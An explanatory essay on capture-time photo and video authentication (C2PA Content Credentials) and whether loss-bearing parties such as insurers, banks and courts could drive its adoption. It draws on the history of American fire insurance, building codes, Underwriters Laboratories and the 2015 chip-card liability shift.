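# Can insurers, banks and courts drive the adoption of photo and video authentication at capture?

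## How a photo can be signed when it is taken, and who pays when a fake is believed

In capture-time authentication, the device or app that takes a photo, video or sound recording cryptographically signs it at that moment. Anyone who later receives the file can check what kind of device produced it and whether the contents have changed since. It matters most to people who must act on pictures from strangers, such as an insurer settling a claim, a bank opening an account from a picture of a passport, or a judge deciding whether a jury may see a video. They must now also deal with synthetic evidence, meaning a photo, video, recording or document that someone has made or altered with AI and offers as proof of a fact.

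The main open standard for signing comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It dates from 2021, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. C2PA's signed provenance records, publicly called Content Credentials, show where a file came from and what people or programs did to it. Google's messaging app for Android now reads these records and shows a picture's recorded history, but not whether the picture is real, according to Sood (2026), *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*.

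Most photos are still not signed when they are taken. One theory is that people who lose money or court cases to fakes will change this by insisting on signing, much as fire insurers supposedly insisted on building codes.

### One photo of a dented car

Suppose a driver photographs a dent in her car door with a phone that signs its pictures, then sends the photo to her insurer. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses nearly the same example.

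The phone first turns the sensor's readings into an image file and computes a hash of it. A hash is a fixed-length number that a public formula computes from data of any length. SHA2-256, one of the formulas in C2PA's standard, produces a 256-bit hash. The same data always give the same hash, changing one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to build another image with the same hash.

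Next the phone assembles a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential. It contains a thumbnail and assertions, which are statements about the photo such as the camera model. One assertion, the "hard binding", holds the photo's hash. The phone then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a structure called the claim (unrelated to an insurance claim), and signs the claim. This one signature protects both the photo and the assertions. If someone enlarges the dent, the photo no longer matches the hard binding. If they change the hard binding to match the altered photo, it no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature check fails.

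The signature itself depends on a pair of keys. The private key stays inside secure hardware in the phone, and the public key travels with the file. Writing *h* for the hash of the claim, the phone computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *h*)

and anyone can then compute Verify(public key, *h*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s*. Knowing the public key does not help a forger to work out the private one.

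A forger could still generate a new pair of keys and sign with those, so the checker needs a reason to trust the public key. The certificate provides that reason, as a certification authority's signed statement that the key belongs to a particular product. Web browsers and signed PDFs rely on the same type of certificate, as C2PA (2025) pointed out in a white paper answering critics. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and checking software that conforms to the standard must consult it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide *Trust lists*. Before a camera or app can get a certificate, its maker has to put it through C2PA's conformance and security evaluation. The certificate records an assurance level, which indicates how much scrutiny the product passed.

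In the core standard, the certificate identifies the phone model or camera app that made the picture. The insurer does not learn who held the phone unless the parties use an optional identity extension.

When the photo arrives, the insurer's software runs the three checks listed in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study by Microsoft staff (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). The file must contain a signed manifest, the signature must come from a valid certificate that leads back to the trust list, and a fresh hash of the photo must equal the one in the manifest. If all three checks succeed, the photo is bit for bit the one that the phone signed.

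A failed check means much less than a successful one. The driver may have cropped the photo in an editor that ignores Content Credentials, which breaks the match just as a forgery would. Social media sites often strip the manifest or recompress the image. C2PA lets the maker store a copy of the manifest online and hide a mark in the picture that leads back to it. A phone with reception can ask an outside authority to confirm that the photo and manifest existed at a given moment. A phone at a roadside without reception cannot, and its manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires unless somebody adds a time-stamp first.

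### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature supports only the claim that a particular device recorded these pixels and that nobody has changed them since. The mathematics of signatures provides very strong support that the pixels are unchanged. Confidence that the device recorded them depends on its engineering, for which the evidence is more mixed.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, but in its own study Young and colleagues concluded that a conventional offline camera or recorder cannot give high-confidence results unless the maker builds in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware that the owner cannot tamper with. The problem is worst on a personal computer, where the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that decides what to sign. Writing in January 2026, they considered phones easier to secure, because phone operating systems isolate apps and can report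 interference. That August, Buchanan (2026) showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that someone who defeats an Android phone's built-in protections can make it sign a picture that its sensor never recorded, even though the camera app he chose held C2PA's highest current security rating.

Cameras that follow C2PA sign a photo in the main processor, so in principle an attacker inside the camera could also swap the photo on its way there from the sensor. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a chip from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, that prevents this by signing inside the sensor. Makers would have to redesign their sensors to use it, whereas they can add C2PA signing to some existing products with a software update. Apple's Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, also signs at the sensor.

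Apple's advertising promises a way to verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw", as quoted in Gregory's *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). At best, a signature can verify only that, and a sensor records the light from a television as faithfully as the light from a car door. Someone can therefore show a fake picture on a good screen, photograph the screen with a signing camera, and get a fake with a valid signature. Developers raised this objection to Apple's design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

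People are bad at spotting photos taken of a screen. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, showed 43 adults sixteen photos each, eight originals and eight that the researchers had photographed from a large television. The participants knew that some of the photos were of screens, but they still classified only 50.15% correctly, about what guessing would give. They were mostly students at one university, looking at a laptop, so a trained claims handler might do somewhat better, though one who wasn't looking for photos of screens might do worse.

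To solve this, the researchers compared two depth maps of the scene, one measured by the phone's depth sensor and one that a program estimated from the picture alone. When someone photographs a screen, the sensor measures a flat surface but the picture appears to have depth, and this mismatch reveals the screen. The method reached 94.81% accuracy with 0.02% false alarms on an iPhone 14 Pro, but only 74.03% accuracy with 17.78% false alarms on a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* now includes a similar check that the subject was three-dimensional, though only for still images as of December 2026.

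How useful depth is to an insurer depends on what the photo shows. A car door has curves and a street behind it, so a flat reading would be suspicious. A flat reading of a repair invoice would be normal, because the invoice itself is flat. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot catch a re-photographed contract with altered text, and the same must hold for invoices, receipts and medical bills.

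No sensor helps against a staged scene. A dent in a claim photo may be real but older than the policy, on someone else's car of the same model, or made by the owner with a hammer. Signing stops people from inventing pictures, but it doesn't prevent most older kinds of insurance fraud, except where a trustworthy date and location help.

### Detection and watermarks

Forensic detection instead examines the finished file. An examiner, or more often a program, looks for traces of fabrication or editing. This needs nobody's cooperation and works on a photo from any camera, signed or not, but it is prone to error. Young and colleagues guessed that Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. They cited research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70%, meaning that more than three in ten of the pictures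 they flagged as fake were real. In other research, deliberate attacks often pushed the share of fakes caught below 70% and sometimes below 30%.

Even the optimistic figure is a problem for an insurer that handles thousands of photos. Suppose it receives 10,000 claim photos, 100 of them fake, and the detector is wrong about 5% of the fakes and 5% of the honest photos. It flags 95 fakes and 495 honest photos, so about five flags in six fall on honest customers. The insurer can use these flags to decide which claims a person should look at, but hardly to refuse payment. Young and colleagues also describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so each fake it misses does more damage.

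Companies that run image generators can add a watermark, an invisible signal in the picture itself that a later check can use to identify it as AI-generated. Unlike a manifest, a watermark can survive compression and many other edits. But skilled attackers can remove watermarks, and people who run open-source generators on their own machines don't have to add them. A watermark is therefore useful evidence that a photo of a dent came from a generator, but the absence of one is very weak evidence that the photo is real.

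A watermark can also be used to discredit a genuine photo. Someone can run the photo through an AI editor, make a trivial change and circulate the new version, which now carries a truthful mark of AI editing. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. It matters in disputes, where one side gains if the other side's honest evidence looks fake.

The Microsoft study also covers fingerprints, approximate hashes that stay nearly the same after small edits. An insurer could use them to find the same photo of a dent in two claims. Because fingerprints sometimes match unrelated pictures, the study recommends them for manual investigation, not automatic decisions.

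Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of them depended on a signed manifest whose hash matches, either a valid one carried in the file or a stored one found through a watermark. However, the exercise assumed signing in a secure data centre, which is easier to protect than a phone at the roadside.

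### Managed capture and open signing

A company that wants signed photos has two ways to get them. With open signing, an ordinary camera or phone signs every picture, or only those taken with the feature turned on, and anyone can check the signature without a prior arrangement. C2PA aims for this. With managed capture, the company requires the customer to take the photo inside an app or web page it controls. For example, a driver would report a dented door, receive a link, and photograph the door through it.

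Managed capture avoids several of the difficulties above. The picture goes straight to the insurer, so no messaging service can strip its record. The insurer can ask for a second angle or a short video on the spot, which makes it harder to pass off a photo of a screen. Managed capture also needs no agreement with phone makers and no public trust list. But it covers only pictures that people take after the company gets involved. That excludes the photo the driver took at the scene, a passer-by's video and footage from a shop's security camera.

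The difference affects whether those who bear the losses will make signing common. An insurer can protect itself quite well with managed capture and never ask for photos signed by ordinary cameras. Its fraud losses might then fall without any increase in the number of photos with Content Credentials.

### Who pays, and what they can do about it

The loss-bearing party is whoever ends up paying, or losing a case, when someone accepts a fake as real. If an insurer pays $3,000 for a dent that exists only in a faked photo, it has lost $3,000, though it will try to recover the money through premiums. A bank that opens an account based on a fake passport photo may have to cover what the fraudster steals.

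An insurer can refuse unsigned photos. This would do the most to drive adoption, but it is also the hardest step to take, because today it would turn away mostly honest people whose phones do not sign. C2PA itself discourages the practice. Its C2PA explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that the absence of a record should not by itself count against a file. There is also a coordination failure, in which everyone would gain if all adopted signing but nobody gains by going first. The first insurer to refuse unsigned photos loses customers to its rivals, and a phone maker has little reason to add signing while no insurer asks for it. A California law may help a little. As Young and colleagues summarise it, makers of capture devices produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must offer users the option of including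 provenance data, though users may not routinely choose it.

The insurer's second option is to offer better terms for signed photos. It could settle claims faster when the photos are signed, or charge less to a car-hire firm that photographs every vehicle with signing cameras. A safeguard that an insurer demands before it will give cover or a better price is called an underwriting requirement. Offering better terms drives away fewer customers than refusal does, but the insurer has to know how much fraud the safeguard prevents to set the discount accurately.

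The third is a liability shift, a rule that moves a loss to the party that failed to adopt a safeguard. An insurer might write into its contract with a repair shop that the shop repays any claim that relied on its unsigned photos and proved false. The shop can buy a signing camera, and the rule gives it a reason to. The same rule would be harsh on the driver, who did not choose what her phone can do. A liability shift also needs someone with authority over both sides, through a contract, a payment network's rules or a statute.

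Insurers and banks pay losses out of their own funds, but a court that believes a fake video loses no money. Its decision puts the loss on the litigant the video was used against, who can keep the video out only by persuading the judge to exclude it. The word "authentication" also has a different meaning in law, where it refers to showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. A witness can often do this by testifying, without any cryptography.

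## Fire insurers and building codes in the United States

The hopeful argument that insurers can drive the adoption of signed photos draws on the history of fire insurance. American cities burned often in the nineteenth century, and insurers often could not pay. The great fires in Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872 bankrupted 100 of them. Over the following decades insurers paid for safety research, inspected cities and wrote model building codes, and the city-wide fires stopped. *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, tells this story and urges today's insurers to do the same for floods and wildfires. One of the histories it quotes, *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force* (Brearley, 1916), has an introduction by the general manager of the insurers' own association, so the story is worth checking against less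 friendly accounts.

### The mill owners who insured each other

Zachariah Allen had fitted his woollen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, with fire doors and other protections. In 1835 insurers raised premiums for all mill owners, regardless of their record of losses, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*. Allen's insurer refused his request for a lower rate, so he and other owners set up a mutual company, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and admitted only well-protected mills. The company returned any premiums left over at the end of a policy term to its members, according to FM's *Our history*. FM is the modern successor of this company and its sister companies, which became known as the factory mutuals.

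Edward Atkinson, who became president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual in 1878, recalled in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (1900) that around 1850 he asked the president of a prosperous Boston insurer whether he would cover cotton mills. The man replied, "We will insure them to burn up at a very low rate," but said he would not insure them against fire at any rate. The Boston fire later ruined his company.

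At first, even the mutuals' officers visited each mill only about once a year and kept no tables of losses. Atkinson cancelled the policies of mills that could not reach a proper standard, began quarterly inspections, and sorted the company's past losses into ten classes of property. In one class, losses had used up more than 60% of the premiums, and in another only 10%. He raised rates for the classes with high losses and made their owners add protection.

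He also looked into small causes, such as the broken lanterns that had started many fires. His staff could not find a single safe lantern in the mills, so they worked with a manufacturer for five years to develop a better one. Fire hose was a harder problem. Some makers advised owners to hang up cheap hose just to satisfy the insurance inspectors, and much of it was worthless.

The largest change was the automatic sprinkler, a ceiling pipe with outlets that open when heat melts a piece of solder. Two of Atkinson's fellow insurers firmly opposed it. He told them that sprinklers had to become a condition of cover, whatever the cost, because factories were getting too large and too fast to insure without them. More than half the installation work was done within ten years, and all of it was done by 1900.

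Over fifty years the company lost an average of 16.5 cents a year for every $100 it insured. The mutuals chose careful owners to begin with, so that low figure does not prove that the safeguards worked. Atkinson's evidence on particular buildings is better. The picker rooms, where workers cleaned raw cotton, were so dangerous that the mutuals at first refused to insure them. After owners added extra protection, losses in proportion to value were lower in the picker rooms than in the main mills. Paper mills had far higher losses than other members until the mutuals raised the mills' rates and got the owners to rebuild. In the ten years before 1900, no paper mill cost Atkinson's company more than $5,000 in a single fire.

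### Putting a price on each defect

The factory mutuals covered only about 4% of insured property in the country. Elsewhere, most owners bought insurance from stock companies, which belong to shareholders, through local agents. In *Fire Insurance in the United States*, an encyclopedia article from 2008, the historian Dalit Baranoff describes how these agents had set rates from personal knowledge of a town. From the 1880s they formed local boards that agreed on common rates, inspected buildings and drew up detailed charts. Some boards adopted schedule rating, in which the rate depends on the features an inspector finds:

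rate = base rate + a charge for each defect − a credit for each protection

An owner without fire doors could now see what their absence cost him every year and compare it with the price of fire doors.

Lower premiums could repay the cost of sprinklers within a few years. Atkinson put that cost at about 3 cents per square foot of floor, or 1% of the value of the property. A mill with 100,000 square feet, worth $300,000 with its contents, would therefore pay $3,000. If the base rate were a hypothetical 50 cents per $100, and the schedule added 25 cents for having no sprinklers, the owner would pay $2,250 a year without them and $1,500 with them. The $750 saved each year would cover the cost of the sprinklers in four years. IIABA's *What You Should Know About Sprinkler Systems*, a guide from an American association of insurance agents, also gives a payback of a few years and calls such savings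 the major incentive for installing sprinklers before the 1940s.

The result depends heavily on the size of the discount. Atkinson estimated that full sprinkler protection would have saved his company at least 4 cents per $100, excluding five exceptional fires. With a discount of only 4 cents, sprinklers would take 25 years to pay for themselves. His members already had pumps, hydrants and regular inspections, so sprinklers would reduce their losses by less. This may be why he made sprinklers compulsory instead of relying on a discount. He also thought avoiding a long shutdown was perhaps worth more to a mill owner than avoiding the damage itself.

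In 1883 Atkinson applied the same reasoning to a city, proposing pumps, wells and rooftop hydrants for 100 acres of Manhattan's dry goods district at a cost of $750,000. Owners there paid at least $1.5 million a year in premiums, so a cut of one tenth would save them $150,000 a year, a 20% annual return. But no single owner could make the investment, and no single insurer would gain much by paying for it. Some owners installed rooftop hydrants, but in 1900 Atkinson still knew of no district with a systematic plan.

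### A mark for safe products

Inspectors can see whether a mill has sprinklers but cannot tell by looking whether a new kind of lamp or wire will start a fire. Electricity made this a pressing problem. Insurers hesitated to cover the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, which had miles of wiring, and hired an electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. The next year two regional insurance groups paid for him to open a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1895 its staff of three carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, according to Crawford and Goh. By 1916 the budget was $300,000 a year.

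Manufacturers paid UL to inspect their products and allow its label on those that passed. An inspector or shopkeeper could trust a labelled lamp without testing it. As sales of labelled goods grew, UL went from issuing 50 million labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the main association of fire insurers, issued rules for installing the products. In 1892 it brought together insurance inspectors who specialised in electric lighting, and in 1897 it published the first National Electrical Code, which its successors still revise every three years.

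C2PA's certificates and trust list do a similar job for cameras to the one the UL label does for other products. But UL's founders had insurers as paying customers from the first year, and manufacturers came to want the label because buyers and insurers valued it. So far, few insurers ask whether a customer's phone has a C2PA certificate.

### Baltimore and the model building code

A mill owner could usually make his mill safe on his own because it stood in its own yard, but a careful owner in a crowded city might have a dangerous neighbour. Atkinson thought the mutual system could not work in cities for this reason. The Baltimore fire of February 1904 supported his view. It destroyed more than 1,500 buildings over some 30 hours. Firefighters came by train from Washington, but their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants, and their makeshift adapters let through little water. Engineers who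 studied the ruins found that the frames of the "fire-proof" buildings had survived but their contents had burned. Rhodes (2015), in *Conflagration in Baltimore*, reports the historian Sara Wermiel's conclusion that such buildings could help to stop a city-wide fire, but not when they were "islands in a sea of firetraps".

Discounts could not solve this, because some owners will always prefer to pay the higher premium and leave their neighbours exposed, whereas a law can bind everyone. In 1905 the National Board published a model building code, a complete draft that a city council could pass as its own ordinance. The Board meant it for large cities and issued a version for small towns in 1914 (Schulte, 2011, *Fire Protection History-Part 44*). Many cities adopted the 1905 code, in whole or with changes.

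The Board also sent out inspectors. By May 1906 its Committee of Twenty had reported on 55 large cities and had recommended improvements along with the model code. This work cost member companies $183,635. Crawford and Goh report that 43 of the cities spent $5 million on their fire defences within eighteen months of the first report. St Louis carried out 55% of the committee's suggestions within a year of its first inspection.

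It is hard to say how much of this spending the inspectors caused. The San Francisco earthquake and fire of April 1906 gave cities reason enough to buy fire engines. Baranoff told Rhodes that the building code had long been in preparation, and that the two fires made cities and states more willing to adopt it. But many cities also wanted lower premiums for their residents, and the committee's reports listed what to fix. The Board had no authority over any city, whereas the card networks were later able to move the cost of fraud onto shops without chip readers.

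### Who did the work

Wermiel's *The Fireproof Building* gives governments more of the credit, according to a review by McSwain (2000). Fireproof buildings cost far more than ordinary ones, so few private owners wanted them. In her account, government contracts and building codes gave architects, engineers and manufacturers a reason to develop new materials. Before 1850 the country had only about a dozen buildings with fireproof masonry vaults, and the federal government had built most of them.

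Codes also covered dangers that mattered little to property insurers. The Iroquois Theatre in Chicago had fireproof floors and roofs, but 581 people died in a fire there in 1903 because the exits were so bad. When the New York building that housed the Triangle Shirtwaist Company caught fire in 1911, the structure survived well, but some doors opened inward and one may have been locked. New rules on exits followed both fires. An insurer that looked only at damage to buildings would have had little reason to ask for those rules.

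McSwain complains that Wermiel's book says little about the insurers' organisations, but insurers and engineers were never sharply divided. Merrill was an engineer who also advised the National Board. The National Fire Protection Association's members in 1905 included the American Institute of Architects and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers as well as many insurers' boards, according to the roster reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 38* (2011). The association had written its own rules for fireproof construction before it saw the Board's draft code, and the two documents differed on only two points, according to the committee report in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 42*.

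Fire insurers paid for much of the testing and drafting behind building codes, but cities made the rules binding. New York and Boston were already regulating fire escapes and exits in the nineteenth century.

### Did insurers want fewer fires?

An insurer earns more from a large premium than from a small one. If it collects $100 in premiums and pays $55 in losses, it has $45 left for expenses and profit. If prevention halves both, it has $22.50. Marc Schneiberg, a sociologist who has studied the industry, told Rhodes that many executives did not care about high losses as long as premiums rose in proportion. He also said that rates in 1904 typically did not reward fire-resistant construction, which means that schedule rating had not yet spread far. Maynard Metcalf, a zoologist who wrote about fire in 1916, argued that insurance removed the individual's motive for preventing fires, because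 buying a policy was simpler than building well.

The agents had an even clearer reason to resist, because they earned a commission on each premium. Schneiberg (2005), in *Combining New Institutionalisms*, found that the companies' commission payments rose from about 5% of premiums in the 1850s to over 20% by 1900 and 30% by the 1930s. At 20%, the agent for the mill in the example would earn $450 a year before the sprinklers went in and $300 afterwards. The factory mutuals avoided this problem. They had no agents, commissions or shareholders, so the members kept whatever prevention saved.

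By 1906 the stock companies had begun to change their minds. The San Francisco fire that year wiped out all the underwriting profit the industry had made since 1860. When companies tried to recover their losses by raising rates, customers and state legislatures resisted, and large manufacturers could switch to the mutuals. A New York legislative committee led by Edwin Merritt investigated the industry in 1910 and 1911. Merritt asked an insurance executive, Edward Beddall, whether the idea was to reduce losses and let premiums take care of themselves. Beddall answered, "The premiums will go down quickly if you reduce losses."

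Schneiberg's figures raise some doubt about that promise. Insurers paid out about 55% of premiums for losses at the turn of the century. In states with well-organised insurers, such as New York, that share fell to the low 40s between 1912 and 1920, and in the 1940s it fell as low as 34% in the southern states where one association set rates. He warns that the data are patchy and hard to compare, but if they are roughly right, insurers kept a good part of the savings from safer buildings.

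### Setting rates together, and the law against it

Seventy-five companies formed the National Board in 1866 to fix uniform rates across the country, but renewed competition had ended the attempt by 1870. After the Chicago and Boston fires, the Board tried again with more than 1,000 local boards and failed. In 1877 it left rates to boards of local agents and turned to fire prevention and statistics. By 1905, the body that wrote the codes was therefore separate from the bodies that set prices, though many of the same companies backed both.

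Setting rates jointly helped insurers prevent fires. Insurers needed each other's loss records to know what a defect cost, but a company that competed on price would keep its records to itself. Often 20 or more companies each covered $1,000 or $2,000 of a large commercial building, so if one of them paid for a thorough inspection, most of the benefit would have gone to its rivals. An association could spread the cost. It could also promise a city lower rates in return for a building code, which no single company could do.

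Baranoff puts more weight on solvency. Insurers that did not undercut one another could build up reserves for the next great fire. Policyholders recovered only about 40% of what insurers owed them in Chicago and about 70% in Boston, but around 90% in Baltimore and San Francisco. In Baranoff's view, the associations first made insurers able to pay for fires and later helped reduce the number of fires.

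Customers saw the insurers' joint rate-setting as a cartel. Ohio banned agreements on rates in 1885, and by 1906 nineteen states had such laws. The laws had limited effect because insurers set up private bureaus that published "advisory" rates. The Merritt Committee then proposed letting companies keep setting rates together if the state reviewed the rates and stopped unfair discrimination. Schneiberg counts 33 states that passed laws regulating rates between 1909 and 1928. Pressure from customers contributed to this regulation. Schneiberg and Bartley (2001), in *Regulating American Industries*, found that states were more likely to regulate where farmers and small businesses could challenge the companies, which one would not expect if insurers had simply written the laws for themselves.

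In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance, in a case against the South-Eastern Underwriters Association. Congress responded within a year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left regulation to the states and gave insurers a limited exemption from antitrust law. Nearly every state then passed laws that let insurers set rates jointly under supervision, so the ruling at first strengthened this practice.

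Competition did more to end it. From the 1950s, companies such as State Farm and Allstate sold policies without independent agents and undercut the old rates by 10% to 40%. By the 1970s the bureaus' rates were again officially only advisory. Several bureaus merged in 1971 into the Insurance Services Office, according to Property Insurance Coverage Law, a legal blog, and it still supplies data to insurers. Building codes outlasted the old rate agreements because by then they were law.

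### The conditions that made it work

**Fire losses were large and measurable.** Insurers faced about $55 million in claims from the Baltimore fire alone. From 1914, the National Board's Actuarial Bureau collected loss figures in a uniform format, so companies could estimate what a safeguard was worth. Losses from fake photos are harder to measure, because a successful fake looks like an ordinary claim and the insurer may never learn that it lost money.

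Fire insurers could inspect a building's safeguards. A sprinkler system stays in place for decades, and an inspector can test it at each visit. Software can check a photo's signature for almost nothing, so checking is easier for insurers now than it was in 1900. But people can still use a safeguard only to pass the check, as they did with the cheap hose, for example by pointing a phone that signs its photos at a screen.

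**In fire insurance, the person who paid for the safeguard got the discount.** A mill owner who bought sprinklers paid a lower premium. Photo authentication is different because a driver who photographs her dented door does not build her phone, and the company that builds it does not pay for her car insurance. The closest fire-safety precedent for solving this problem is the UL label. Lamp makers got no insurance discount either, but they paid for testing because their customers wanted labelled goods.

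**Fire insurers acted together**, sharing inspectors, loss records, the cost of UL and, for decades, prices. American insurers can still pool loss data, but each now mostly sets its own prices. An agreement among them to refuse unsigned photos, or to offer a common discount for signed ones, would have to fit within the industry's limited antitrust exemption of 1945. Allen's mill owners did not need an agreement with other insurers because they insured only one another.

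## Chip cards: moving fraud losses to whoever had not upgraded

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks set rules that bind both the banks that issue their cards and the shops that accept them, a power the fire insurers lacked. In October 2015 the networks used those rules to end a long standoff over chip cards in the United States.

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal can copy the data to a blank card and use it in any shop that reads stripes. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code can't be used for another one. The economist Sullivan explained in *Can Smart Cards Reduce Payments Fraud and Identity Theft?* (2008) that in the stronger designs this code is a digital signature, which the chip makes with a secret key stored on the card. A signing camera signs a photo in much the same way.

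The chip helps only if the shop's terminal can read it. Otherwise the shop swipes the stripe, which banks kept on the back of the card.

### Why banks and shops both waited

Before the change, if a criminal used a counterfeit card in an American shop, the bank that had issued the real card usually bore the loss. The shop kept its payment, so it had little reason to buy a terminal that would mostly save the bank money. The bank, in turn, would save that money only at shops that had bought terminals. A chip card cost about $2 to make and a stripe card cost pennies, according to an estimate quoted by Cooper and Zywicki in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud*. A bank with 20 million customers would therefore have spent about $40 million on cards that most shops could not read. The whole transition would cost at least $6 billion, according to the Congressional Research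 Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016). (EMV stands for Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which developed the chip standard.)

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin thought American banks had arguably been right to wait (*Why the US Doesn't have Chip-and-PIN Credit Cards Yet*, 2014). American shops had used terminals that checked each card with the bank since the early 1980s, so banks could cancel a stolen card quickly. Forgery was a small problem, and chips did nothing about people who applied for cards under false names. In Europe, fewer shops had such terminals, and crime was rising. European countries switched to chip cards in the 2000s, and in many of them the government pushed for the change. The United Kingdom started in 2002 and had almost finished by 2006, according to *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas,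 2018).

Bellovin also described a disadvantage of going first. The retailer Target both issued and accepted its own credit cards, so it could upgrade both sides at once, and it tried chips about ten years before he wrote. Chip payments took longer, which caused queues that its competitors did not have. American Banker's *Lessons from Target's Miss in Smart Cards* gives an outside estimate that the abandoned programme, which included about 37,000 terminals, cost $40 million. But Target wanted the chips mainly for a loyalty scheme with digital coupons, as SecureIDNews pointed out in *Smart Visa wasn't about security* (2014), so the failure is weak evidence that chips could not pay for themselves by preventing fraud.

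The calculation changed when criminals learned to break into shops' payment systems and install programs that copied each card's data just before the system encrypted it. The United States had about a quarter of the world's card payments but about half of the losses to card fraud, and it was the last major market where a copied stripe was still easy to use.

### The standoff as a game

A simple game with one bank and one shop, using invented figures, shows why neither side upgraded. Counterfeit cards cost the bank $9 million a year and the shop another $4 million in disputes and break-ins to its payment system. Chip cards would cost the bank $3 million a year, and chip terminals would cost the shop the same. Counterfeiting stops only if both upgrade. The table gives each side's total yearly cost in millions of dollars, so lower is better.

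| | Shop buys chip terminals | Shop keeps stripe readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank issues chip cards** | Bank 3, shop 3 | Bank 12, shop 4 |
| **Bank issues stripe cards** | Bank 9, shop 7 | Bank 9, shop 4 |

This game has two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither side can save money by changing its own choice while the other side's stays the same.

If the bank and the shop have both upgraded to chips, each pays $3 million a year. The bank would pay $9 million if it alone went back to stripes, and the shop would pay $4 million if it alone did, so both keep their chips. If neither has upgraded, the bank pays $9 million and the shop pays $4 million. The bank would pay $12 million if it issued chip cards alone, and the shop would pay $7 million if it bought terminals alone, so neither upgrades. This is a coordination failure, because together they lose $13 million a year when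 they could lose $6 million, and neither can fix it alone.

The same reasoning works for any figures. Write *L* for the bank's counterfeit loss, *d* for the shop's own loss, and *c*<sub>B</sub> and *c*<sub>S</sub> for what the upgrade costs the bank and the shop. Staying with stripes is always stable, because upgrading alone costs money and prevents nothing. Upgrading together is stable only if

*L* > *c*<sub>B</sub> and *d* > *c*<sub>S</sub>

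Real banks deal with many shops, some of which upgrade early. If a fraction *p* of the counterfeit losses would occur at shops with chip terminals, chip cards save the bank *pL* and are worth issuing only when *pL* > *c*<sub>B</sub>. With the figures in the table, each bank does better to wait until *p* exceeds one third.

### The rule that took effect in October 2015

Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover announced the liability shift in 2011 and 2012. From 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal would bear the loss if a criminal used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there. The bank would still bear the loss if it had not issued a chip card, or if both it and the shop had upgraded. The networks did not require anyone to upgrade, so a shop could keep its stripe reader if it accepted the risk.

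The networks enforced the rule through chargebacks. A cardholder reports a strange purchase to the bank. If the bank believes the shop is liable, the company that processes the shop's payments takes the money back from the shop's account. The shop can dispute the chargeback.

Only the top right cell of the table changes. If the bank issues chip cards and the shop keeps its stripe readers, the $9 million counterfeit loss moves to the shop, so the bank pays $3 million and the shop pays $13 million. Whatever the shop does, the bank now pays $3 million with chip cards and $9 million without them, so it issues them. The shop then buys the terminals, because it pays $3 million with them and $13 million without. Staying with stripes is no longer stable. The bank's decision also no longer depends on *p*, because a chip card now protects the bank even at a shop that can't read it.

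The shop in the table also ends up slightly better off, paying $3 million a year instead of $4 million, but that depends on the invented figure for its own losses. If counterfeits had cost it only $1 million a year, it would never have bought terminals voluntarily. The new rule would then have raised its costs from $1 million to $3 million while cutting the bank's from $9 million to $3 million. For a shop like that, the rule solved a coordination problem but also made the shop pay for the bank's savings.

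Fuel stations had more time. The networks first set October 2017 as the date for pumps, then moved it to October 2020 because converting them was slower and more expensive, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*.

### Adoption and counterfeit fraud after the shift

Banks moved first, as the game predicts. Visa had about 160 million chip cards in the United States in September 2015 and more than 521 million in June 2019. Shops followed more slowly. About 392,000 locations accepted chips when the rule took effect, and more than 3.5 million, or roughly 75% of storefronts, did by March 2019, according to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS, a payments news site. Visa (2016) put the share at 36% one year after the rule took effect.

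A chip gives no protection if the shop swipes the card, so the best measure is the share of in-person payments that used a chip card at a chip terminal. For credit cards and ordinary debit cards, this share rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. Almost all of the growth came after the losses moved, even though the card networks had announced the date three or four years earlier and Europe had shown for a decade that the technology worked. Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway because of the data breaches at American retailers.

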